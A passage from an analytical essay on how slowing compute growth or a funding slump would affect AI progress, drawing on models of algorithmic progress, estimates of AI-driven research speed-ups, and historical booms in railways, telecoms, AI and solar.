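| One working month (160 hours) | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
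| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 41 months | 29 months |

If the slowdown began in a year, models would reach the nearer milestone before it had any effect, and the further one about nine months late. At half today's growth rate, the doubling time would be almost exactly the seven months seen from 2019 to 2025, a pace that impressed people then.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

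Algorithms have been improving about threefold a year, but in the model above that pace would not last if experimental compute stopped growing. In the simplest case, where *λ* and *β* both equal 1, algorithms would improve 2.1-fold in the first year after it stopped, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third, as ideas became harder to find.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found a more direct link. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To try to trace this gain to particular inventions, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together reduced it by a factor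 of 7.9, well below the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers trained models of different sizes. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to 2023 training runs gives a factor of 352. A better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale.

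In total, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from those two changes, whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. For a very small training run, the whole decade's progress might have produced only a 20-fold gain. The apparently steady stream of inventions may therefore have been mostly a few inventions whose benefits grew as developers bought more compute.

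If this is right, measured algorithmic progress would slow as soon as training runs stopped growing, rather than gradually as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. The next big invention would also get harder to find, because its advantage might not show up in small experiments.

The evidence has large gaps, though. The biggest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. The study also covers nothing after 2023, which leaves out reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that some estimates of algorithmic progress could change almost tenfold if their statistical assumptions were relaxed, and that most of the progress might come from better training data. A developer short of money might be able to keep improving its data after it stopped buying chips, although good data also costs money.

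*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how strongly capability could depend on scale. In its extreme case, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling algorithm quality alone leaves capability at 100, but doubling compute as well raises it to 400.

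They also give a reason to doubt that such a limit would last. Researchers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do. Past data cannot show how well this would work, since AI developers have not faced a long period without growth in compute.

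### Could AI researchers replace the missing compute?

If compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve fifteenfold a year instead of threefold to match the previous combined pace of compute and algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 2.5 times as fast. AI systems that do research are the most plausible way to achieve this.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested counting human researchers as an input alongside experimental compute. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI could add research labour much faster than hiring does. If compute had been growing fivefold a year before its growth was halved, the same formula gives a slowdown of 38% if effective labour tripled every year and 30% if it grew tenfold.

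But AI systems that do research also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer that lost compute would have to choose between running fewer of these systems and running fewer experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the case that abundant AI labour could largely overcome a shortage of chips. It uses an economic formula in which the pace of algorithmic progress depends on compute *K* and research labour *L*:

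pace = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

The number *ρ* measures how well labour can replace compute. If *ρ* is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour cannot raise the pace above 2^(−1/*ρ*) times its present level.

| *ρ* | Fastest possible pace on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times the present pace |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 0 | no ceiling |

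Economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. It argues that unlimited brilliant researchers would surely speed up progress more than sixfold, because they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips.

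Maintaining the old pace on fixed compute is a much easier goal than the explosive growth Forethought has in mind. At a *ρ* of −0.4, speeding up algorithmic progress 2.5-fold would take about eleven times as much effective research labour, and labour would have to keep increasing after that as ideas became harder to find. At −1, no amount of labour would be enough.

Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that fixed compute allows only a fixed number of them. Forethought answers that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute over the past decade, so the world has enough compute for fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. That answer is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because the growth in the size of training runs may itself have produced much of the measured progress.

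In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on how AI developers responded to changing prices to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. This elasticity is above 1 when one input can easily replace the other and 0 when it cannot replace it at all. They estimated 2.58 for labour and compute as a whole, but −0.10, which is within the margin of error of 0, for labour and frontier-sized experiments. The estimates differ because compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, while a frontier-sized experiment has become more expensive. The data cannot show which kind of experiment researchers need. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of AI research, still does not fully account for experimental compute.

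### What AI has done for research so far

METR spent eleven weeks this autumn studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks used, and drops to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to AI assistance.

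Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for a doubling of progress due to AI (quoted in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the part of the study that matters most for predicting the effect of a compute shortage.

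Training compute is also only part of research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this compute reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. He uses a formula in which the pace of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

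In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would need to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of overall progress through labour alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Such answers are probably too optimistic, since people are bad at judging what they would have achieved without a tool.

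Tadepalli's formula also gives a rough estimate of how much cuts to research compute would slow algorithmic progress. In the earlier example of a developer that lost 30% of its compute but protected the compute serving its customers, research compute fell by 42% or 90%, depending on research's share of the total. The 42% cut would slow algorithmic progress by 22%, and offsetting that would take 56% more effective labour. The 90% cut would slow it by 65%, and offsetting that would take nearly seven times as much effective labour.

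Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI-assisted research would keep accelerating, even with no growth in compute or staff, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, if taken at face value and spread over the 16 points between two of its models, works out to about 9% a point.

At 9%, the feedback from better models to faster research has a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Feedback of that strength would eventually make progress 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as the same growth in compute and staff would without feedback. Because the feedback multiplies the effect of growth in these inputs, halving that growth would still halve the rate of progress, though from a higher starting rate. A large speed-up from AI therefore doesn't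 prove that AI research has become independent of funding, which would require feedback above the threshold.

The feedback seems to be getting stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. Their best evidence against this is an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers continued to find improvements at higher spending. For now, AI labour could probably make up for a moderate cut in compute, but there is little evidence that it could replace years of compute growth.

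### Lead times and the chips already running

Larger projects involve longer waits, which could slow compute growth considerably even without financial strain. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay it until 2035.

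If spending takes ten years instead of five to reach the same level, its growth rate halves on a logarithmic scale. If chips also get 1.5 times better per dollar each year, the growth rate of compute falls by only about a third. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 5.4 months. Epoch AI acknowledges that the delays could be shorter than it assumed. For example, xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days.

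This slowdown has not appeared yet, as compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing faster than in Epoch AI's example. In a later analysis, Epoch AI warns that within a few years the top developers may use so much of the world's compute that their share can't keep growing. Their compute growth would then depend on how quickly chips are produced, and AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

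In the earlier toy example, annual spending on chips that last five years doubled every year until it either levelled off or halved. If each year's chips also do 1.5 times as much work per dollar as the previous year's, total compute triples every year before that change. The table assumes that the time horizon initially doubles every 3.6 months and responds immediately and in proportion to changes in compute growth.

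| Year after the change | Compute growth, spending flat | Doubling time | Compute growth, spending halved | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0-fold | 3.6 months | 3.0-fold | 3.6 months |
| 1 | 2.0-fold | 5.7 months | 1.5-fold | 9.9 months |
| 2 | 1.7-fold | 7.1 months | 1.5-fold | 10.0 months |
| 3 | 1.6-fold | 8.1 months | 1.5-fold | 10.2 months |
| 4 | 1.6-fold | 8.9 months | 1.4-fold | 10.7 months |

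Flat spending would return progress to roughly its 2019–2025 pace. Halving spending would slow it further, but the time horizon would still more than double every year. Both results assume that chip makers keep improving their products, which they might do more slowly if their sales fell. Scale-dependent algorithms would not add to the slowdown, because the calculation already assumes that algorithmic progress falls in step with compute.

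If developers and cloud companies stopped buying chips, the compute in use would be 97% of its original level after two years and 89% after three. Few chips would wear out early on because the stock has been tripling every year, so most of it is recent. The compute in use would then fall to 67% in the fourth year and to nothing in the fifth. Progress in the first three years would come almost entirely from better algorithms, which would improve more slowly each year unless AI labour made up the difference.

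### When one developer fails

If only one developer runs out of money, its chips and researchers still exist. Demand for the chips would probably be strong, since rivals are trying to increase their share of the world's compute and many other companies use AI chips too. But a new owner may not be able to use them for frontier research immediately. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chips, made by Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the software for moving work between them took years to build, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A rival that had only used Nvidia's chips would have to adapt its software before it could train a model on Google's, while Google could start using them much sooner.

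Researchers can move more easily than data centres, and they take their knowledge with them. A developer's failure might even reduce wasted effort, because developers keep their methods secret and often run the same experiments as each other. In the innovation equation, such duplication corresponds to a *λ* below 1. If *λ* were 0.5, permanently losing a fifth of the sector's research compute would initially slow algorithmic progress by only 11%. For the same reason, rivals would gain less than proportionally from taking over the failed developer's chips.

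A developer that survives with less compute can also try to follow the leaders. Epoch AI describes three ways to do this: improving algorithms and data faster than richer rivals, copying their innovations, and training on text their models produce. Only the first could put a developer ahead. The other two are cheap ways to catch up, but they stop working if every developer is short of money, because someone has to pay for the original discovery. A struggling company that keeps pace with the frontier is therefore poor evidence that the whole sector could manage with less.

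### Would a strained developer cut research or customer service first?

Rao also said that Anthropic can move its compute between developing models, speeding up its own staff's work and serving customers. If money ran short, its choice among these would probably depend on the reason for the shortage.

If investors stopped providing money while customers were still waiting for capacity, the quickest way to raise cash would be to move chips from research to serving those customers. At Anthropic's cost of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, each dollar's worth of compute it moved could bring in more than six dollars. Research would suffer most, even though the business was healthy.

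If customers left instead, extra capacity for serving them would earn nothing. A developer locked into long contracts might use the idle chips for experiments, so its research compute could rise for a while even as its finances got worse.

Anthropic has faced a shortage of compute. AI Productivity's *Anthropic CEO* reports that the company had planned for tenfold growth in early 2026 but grew at an eightyfold annualized rate in the first quarter, and that customers had capacity problems. Yet over the first half of the year, Anthropic spent four times as much on research compute as on serving customers. This suggests that it was willing to disappoint some customers to protect its research. It had plenty of investors' money at the time, so a company that needed cash to pay its suppliers might choose differently.

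Managers would also have to decide which research to cut. Final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a developer with the same split had to cut its research compute by 42%, it could leave final training runs untouched by cutting experiments by 47%. Its next model might then be as good as planned, but later models would be worse because they would lack the algorithms that the cancelled experiments would have found.

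## What happened to technology after earlier investment booms

No leading AI developer has yet had to make such cuts in a sector-wide slump. The nearest evidence comes from earlier technologies that lost their funding: Britain's railways in the 1840s, telecoms around 2000, AI itself in the 1970s and late 1980s, and solar panels around 2011. The useful facts in each case are how far investment fell, how some technical measure changed, who owned the assets afterwards, and how long they stayed useful.

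### British railways in the 1840s

British investors put £43.9 million into railways in 1847, about 7% of the country's GDP. By 1852, annual investment had fallen by 78%. The table uses figures from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

| Year | Investment (£ million) | Miles open | Traffic revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 |
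| 1850 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 7,336 | 15.0 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 10,433 | 26.4 |

The network almost doubled in the five years when investment collapsed, mainly because railways took years to build. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, spending peaked in 1847, and companies opened the most new track in 1848. Shareholders had lost their enthusiasm by then, but they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. The downturn showed much earlier in Parliament's approvals of new railway, which fell from 4,538 miles in 1846 to 8 in 1850.

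The network kept growing after the boom, but its growth slowed from 30% a year between 1845 and 1848 to 4.5% a year between 1852 and 1860.

Measures of quality are harder to interpret. Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, used timetables to calculate that average train speeds, measured in a straight line between towns, rose from 20.1 miles per hour in 1850 to 23.2 in 1870, or 0.7% a year. Stagecoaches had travelled at 7.8 miles per hour, so most of the gain came with the first trains. Crafts, Mills and Mulatu (2005), in *Total Factor Productivity Growth On Britain's Railways, 1852-1912*, found that the amount of transport the railways produced from a given amount of capital, labour and coal rose by 31% between 1852 and 1860. Neither series begins before the crash, so they cannot show whether it slowed improvement.

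Part of the productivity gain probably came from traffic filling lines that companies had built too early. Revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and did not pass its 1845 level until 1856.

Investors did badly throughout. Odlyzko reports in *The Railway Mania* (2012) that an index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Promoters had promised lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of the cost before running expenses. The lines cost 50–100% more than that, and new ones mostly brought in £1,000–1,500 a mile each year, or 2.5–5% of their cost.

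Railway passengers did better than shareholders. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, found that passenger numbers grew by 180% during the 1840s while passenger receipts grew by 109%, so the average passenger paid a quarter less. Dividends fell from 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% by the end of 1850.

Established companies ended up with much of the new track. Their average network grew from 36 miles in 1843 to 153 miles in 1850, through construction and mergers. Campbell and Turner compare their position to a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might have earned more if none had expanded, but any company that held back would have left the route to a rival. Returns had fallen across the industry by 1850, but companies with larger networks still earned higher returns than those with smaller ones. Heavy spending can therefore make sense for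 each company even when it leads to large losses for investors as a group.

The railway assets lasted a long time. Crafts and colleagues use a working life of 100 years for track and earthworks and 30 years for trains. Kay (1999), in *tracking the net effect of innovation*, noted that lines financed in the smaller boom of the 1830s were still Britain's main inter-city links. But the historian William Quinn told Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that financing railways through a bubble left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems.

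### Telecoms and the internet around 2000

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, American companies increased their miles of long-distance optical fibre about fivefold. Better equipment let each fibre carry up to 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Demand grew only fourfold, according to *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002), so technical progress had made the glut of capacity far worse.

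Many companies had planned for internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Neowin's *wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut* quotes a 1998 US Commerce Department report that traffic "doubles every 100 days", which would be more than twelvefold growth a year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* estimates that traffic actually about doubled each year.

The claim had been roughly true shortly before. By Odlyzko's estimates, traffic on the main American internet links rose from 16 terabytes in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, doubling about every 112 days. Growth then slowed sharply, but people kept repeating the old rate.

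They also applied it to the whole network, although the internet used only a tenth of long-distance capacity in 1997. Odlyzko's shares and growth rates for that year are enough to reproduce the fourfold rise in demand.

| Type of traffic | Share in 1997 | Yearly growth | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
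| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

If internet traffic had really doubled every 100 days, its figure in the last column would have been about 248,000 instead of 160.

Odlyzko tested such claims by projecting the growth rates back in time. In 2000, the chief scientist of UUNET, a large internet carrier, said that its network had consistently grown tenfold a year. At that rate, UUNET would have had the equivalent of only about 2,000 miles of basic business-grade line in mid-1994, which is hard to believe of a national carrier. The railway boom had produced similar forecasts. In one story Odlyzko quotes, a consultant counted the sheep at a country fair, assumed as many would travel every day of the year, then doubled or trebled the number to allow for growth.

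*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) dates the crash to 2000, when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic. American carriers then roughly halved their capital spending by 2003. But traffic kept growing at the old rate. Odlyzko estimates traffic of 20,000–35,000 terabytes for December 2000, 40,000–70,000 a year later and 80,000–140,000 for December 2002. *Internet Traffic Growth* also found that traffic was still nearly doubling each year after the crash.

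The glut of fibre capacity is the main reason the fall in spending did so little harm. At the end of 2002, total traffic on the main American links averaged about 300 gigabits per second, while a single fibre with advanced equipment could carry 800 gigabits per second.

Traffic growth did eventually slow, and Odlyzko (2017), in *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic*, puts it at only 20–30% a year in industrialised countries by 2015. He acknowledges that he and Coffman were wrong to forecast that traffic would keep doubling for a decade or more. He attributes the slowdown to broadcast television moving online more slowly than he had expected, and to the growing use of phones, whose small screens and limited batteries favour services that need less data. He does not blame a shortage of capacity, because equipment was improving faster than demand was growing. A slowdown some years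 after a crash may therefore have little to do with the crash.

New owners bought some of the networks cheaply. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on fibre around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, and the fibre stayed useful for decades.

Cheap long-distance capacity did not make internet connections cheap, because most of the cost was in the last stretch to each building. Odlyzko estimated that long-distance capacity accounted for about $2 billion of the $15 billion that American organisations spent on internet connections each year. Compute is a much larger share of an AI developer's costs, so a glut of chips would probably help surviving developers more than the glut of fibre helped internet companies.

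### AI's own funding cuts

AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods now called AI winters. In the 1970s, most of the money came from governments. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and British support shrank to a few universities. Figures for total funding are incomplete, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

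Speech recognition gives a rough idea of the effect. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, spent about $15 million on it between 1971 and 1976. The programme's best system, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, could recognise about 1,000 words in connected speech, which met DARPA's target. DARPA still declined to fund a follow-up, and did not return to speech on a large scale until 1984. In 1988 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx handled a vocabulary of about the same size. It was clearly better because it worked for speakers it had not encountered before, but this was a modest gain for twelve years.

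IBM kept funding its own speech group in the meantime, and the group's statistical methods helped shape later systems. This one wealthy company sustained an important line of research, but it could not replace the whole programme.

The second slump was partly commercial. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules written by hand, and often ran them on Lisp machines, computers designed for AI programming. The market for these machines collapsed from 1987 as ordinary workstations matched their speed at a lower price. Symbolics, the best-known maker, went bankrupt in 1993. Its specialised computers had become obsolete within a few years, and critics expect much the same of today's AI chips.

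These episodes are the best evidence that a loss of funding can slow AI research, but they do not show how much of the slowdown it caused. Funders cut their budgets because the results disappointed them, and some of the methods had reached their limits, so more money for expert systems, for example, might have achieved little.

General-purpose chips also kept improving throughout both slumps, because customers with no interest in AI paid for them. Neural networks, the approach behind current models, later benefited greatly from those cheaper chips. Spending on AI now funds much of the development of the most advanced chips, so a slump in that spending could slow improvements in hardware as well.

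### Solar panels around 2011

Solar manufacturers expanded so quickly in the late 2000s that they could make far more panels than customers wanted. Solyndra in the United States went bankrupt in 2011, and Q-Cells in Germany in 2012. Suntech had recently been the world's largest panel maker, but its main Chinese subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013. Spending on new factory equipment fell by well over half.

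The price of solar panels kept falling, from roughly $2 per watt of capacity in 2010 to about 70 cents in 2013. Annual installations worldwide rose from about 17 gigawatts to 38 over the same period, so the industry's output kept growing while many of its companies failed.

Only part of the fall in price came from technical progress. Panel prices have historically fallen by about 20% each time the total capacity ever installed has doubled. That total rose from about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010 to 138 at the end of 2013, which should have lowered prices by about a third. They fell by almost two-thirds, partly because refined silicon became cheaper and partly because makers were selling at a loss. But panels cost only about 20–25 cents per watt by 2020, so the low prices of 2013 were not just a temporary effect of the glut.

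Surviving solar manufacturers took over many of the failed companies' assets. The South Korean group Hanwha, for example, bought Q-Cells and kept the brand. Factory equipment becomes outdated within several years, but a solar panel can generate electricity for 25 years or more.

The solar slump is a good example of companies failing while their sector continues. Government subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere kept demand growing, so the surviving makers had a reason to keep improving their panels. The slump is much weaker evidence of what happens when customers also stop buying.

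### Does progress follow time or production?

If technologies improved simply with the passage of time, a loss of funding would do little damage. If they improved because companies made more of them, it would do a lot. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these ideas for 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). A version of Moore's law has costs falling by a fixed percentage each year:

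cost = *a* × e^(−*mt*),

where *t* is time. Wright's law has them falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production *x* doubles:

cost = *b* × *x*^(−*w*).

Nagy and colleagues tested each formula by making forecasts from earlier dates, using only the data available then, and comparing them with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law came very close because production of most of these technologies had grown exponentially. If *x* grows at a steady rate *g*, Wright's law becomes a constant times e^(−*wgt*), which is Moore's law with *m* equal to *wg*. Data from a long boom therefore cannot show which law is right.

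The two laws' predictions differ once growth stops. Suppose cumulative production has doubled every year, costs have fallen 20% a year, and the cost today is 100.

| Yearly production from now on | Cost in three years, Moore's law | Cost in three years, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 51 | 51 |
| Stays level | 51 | 74 |
| Falls by half and stays there | 51 | 84 |

AI researchers face the same difficulty, because spending, compute and algorithms all grew together for years. Even a good fit to Wright's law would not prove that production lowers costs, since lower costs also raise production by leading customers to buy more.

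Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer avoided this problem in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) by studying American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered aircraft and ships because it needed them, not because they had become cheap. About half of the fall in costs came from growing experience and the other half from a trend that continued regardless of output. This even split is a weak guide to AI, because building the same aircraft repeatedly is very different from inventing better training methods. If it did apply to AI, a funding slump would slow progress considerably without stopping it.

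Plentiful funding also changes which ideas investors back. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Those that received it when investors were funding many companies were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that reached the stock market were worth more on their first day of trading and held more patents, which later inventors cited more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that when funding is plentiful, investors back riskier and more original companies, not simply worse ones.

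A slump would presumably end many unusual research projects along with the bad ones. The loss would not show in the next generation of models, because those projects take years to produce results, if they ever do.

### The booms that people forget

Accounts of past investment booms mostly cover technologies that survived the crash, so they overstate how often technology survives. Suppose technology kept improving after ten of twenty booms and stalled after the other ten. If historians write about nine of the successes and two of the failures, a reader will find that technology kept improving in 82% of cases, when the true figure is 50%.

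Even very large booms can be forgotten. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, describes a little-known boom that added about as much track as the famous one of the 1840s. The railway boom of the 1830s is also obscure, perhaps because it turned out well. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls it wildly speculative but says it made money for investors. People who use "bubble" only for booms that ended badly will leave out cases like this one, which makes the record of past booms look worse than it was.

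Particular technologies can also fail during a boom that succeeds overall. Harford mentions promoters in the 1830s who proposed trains powered by sails or rockets. In the 1840s the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built a line in Devon on which air pressure pushed the trains, and its owners abandoned the system after about a year of service. Railways survived the crash, but an investor who had backed one particular kind of railway could have lost the money and seen the technology abandoned. Today's approach to AI could also be abandoned, even if AI in general has a long future.

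A fairer study would choose its cases before looking at how they ended. Greenwood, Shleifer and You did this for share prices by taking every American industry whose shares had risen steeply enough. Someone could add a technical measure for each of their 40 industries and track it over the next ten years. Until then, we can use the historical record to describe how a technology survives a crash, but not to estimate how often that happens.

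### How far the comparison with AI holds

Railway track and fibre-optic cable last for decades, but AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that newcomers could use cheap three-year-old chips to challenge the largest technology companies, which could easily afford the latest ones. The outcome would then be more like that of the railways, where established companies took over much of the new track. Storm adds that AI chips and the buildings that house them are hard to use for anything else.

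AI spending pays for power lines and buildings that will outlast the chips, although they account for only a small part of a data centre's cost. It also produces training methods, which don't wear out, though better ones replace them.

The short life of chips matters most if spending stays low. Railway companies could cut investment by 78% and still have a larger network every year, because the old track remained in use. If spending on AI chips fell by 78% and stayed there, total compute would grow almost threefold over the next five years, under the earlier toy assumptions that chips last five years and do 1.5 times as much work per dollar each year. Compute was tripling every year before the fall, so its growth rate would drop to about a fifth of its earlier level, and its doubling time would lengthen from seven or eight months to about 39. If the growth rate of the time horizon also dropped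 to a fifth, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, its doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 18.

This is close to what happened to the railways, whose network grew at about a sixth of its boom-time pace after 1852. Britain still gained a great deal from that slower growth, because railways can be useful without ever more track. AI models would likewise remain useful, and businesses could spend years finding new uses for them. But the next few years of AI would be very different from the last few.

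However, the fibre companies had built capacity that hardly anyone needed, whereas AI developers in late 2026 were paying high prices for scarce chips. This demand makes a sudden glut less likely. It also means that, if funding stopped soon, AI would have no large reserve of idle capacity like the one that let internet traffic keep doubling after 2000.

Large revenues do more to keep a technology in use than to protect its investors from losses. Railway revenue rose every year from 1845 to 1852, but share prices collapsed because the companies had spent too much to earn that revenue. Similarly, AI's revenue is a good reason to expect that someone will keep running the models, but it is weak evidence that shareholders will keep paying for growth.

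AI's richest backers could soften a slump, as IBM did for speech research. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon have large businesses outside AI, whereas the money for Britain's railways in the 1840s came mostly from individuals. But these companies now borrow heavily. Quinn finds the 1840s somewhat reassuring because a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, but that is less reassuring for AI as more of its money comes from lenders.

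## Forecasting progress from money: the record, the errors and how to combine signals

The cloud companies' rising debts are one of many financial signals that people now use to forecast AI progress. Past booms are too few to show how much weight these signals deserve. Recent forecasts provide a more direct test, because many of them can already be compared with what happened. But almost all of them covered years in which AI funding grew quickly, so they cannot show how well anyone would predict the effects of a shortage.

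### Analysts' forecasts of capital expenditure

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street analysts expected the large cloud companies' capital expenditure to grow by about 20% that year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). It grew by more than 50% in both years. In December 2025, the analysts' average forecast for 2026 was $527 billion. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* now puts the 2026 total at $777 billion.

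| Year | Growth analysts expected | Growth that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 20% | 56% |
| 2025 | about 20% | 73% |
| 2026 | about 27% | 87% |

The last column comes from Vanguard's totals, and the 2026 total is still partly an estimate. The two sources may not count exactly the same companies, but that could hardly explain errors of this size.

Analysts' forecasts were much more accurate once the companies had announced their plans. On 29 January 2026, *The $600 billion wave of AI 'capex' growth* (Edwards, 2026) reported that some analysts expected spending growth to slow that year and the next. Eleven days later, after Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had published their budgets, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026) forecast about $750 billion for the five biggest spenders, within 4% of Vanguard's figure. The companies' own plans were also too low, though by less than the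 analysts' earlier forecasts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows the combined plans of the four largest spenders rising from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October.

Forecasts that looked further ahead missed by more. The research firm Creative Strategies once forecast $125 billion for AI computing in 2027 and now forecasts $720 billion (*In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*). Dell'Oro, another research firm, expected a temporary slowdown in 2026 (Data Centre Solutions, *Hyperscalers lead global data center expansion*). It later forecast that worldwide data-centre spending would approach $1 trillion that year, sooner than it had anticipated (Business Journal Daily, *AI Boom Will Drive Data Center Capital Expenditures to $1.7T by 2030*).

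Three misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than they look, because analysts use similar methods every year and rely on statements from the same few companies. Adding 40 percentage points to their growth forecasts would have worked fairly well since 2024. But that rule would fail badly in the first year that spending fell, the year that matters most here.

Analysts now expect the cloud companies to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same every year until 2030. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) divides investment cycles into four phases. Companies first build because new capital earns high returns, then keep building even as borrowing becomes more expensive. They overshoot when the next investment earns less than it costs to finance, and finally they cut back. Analysts may be forecasting flat spending because they expect an overshoot, or only because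 they are reluctant to project rapid growth several years ahead, which is how they went wrong before.

### Forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores

In late 2024 the website AI Digest invited forecasts of AI progress during 2025, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
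|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
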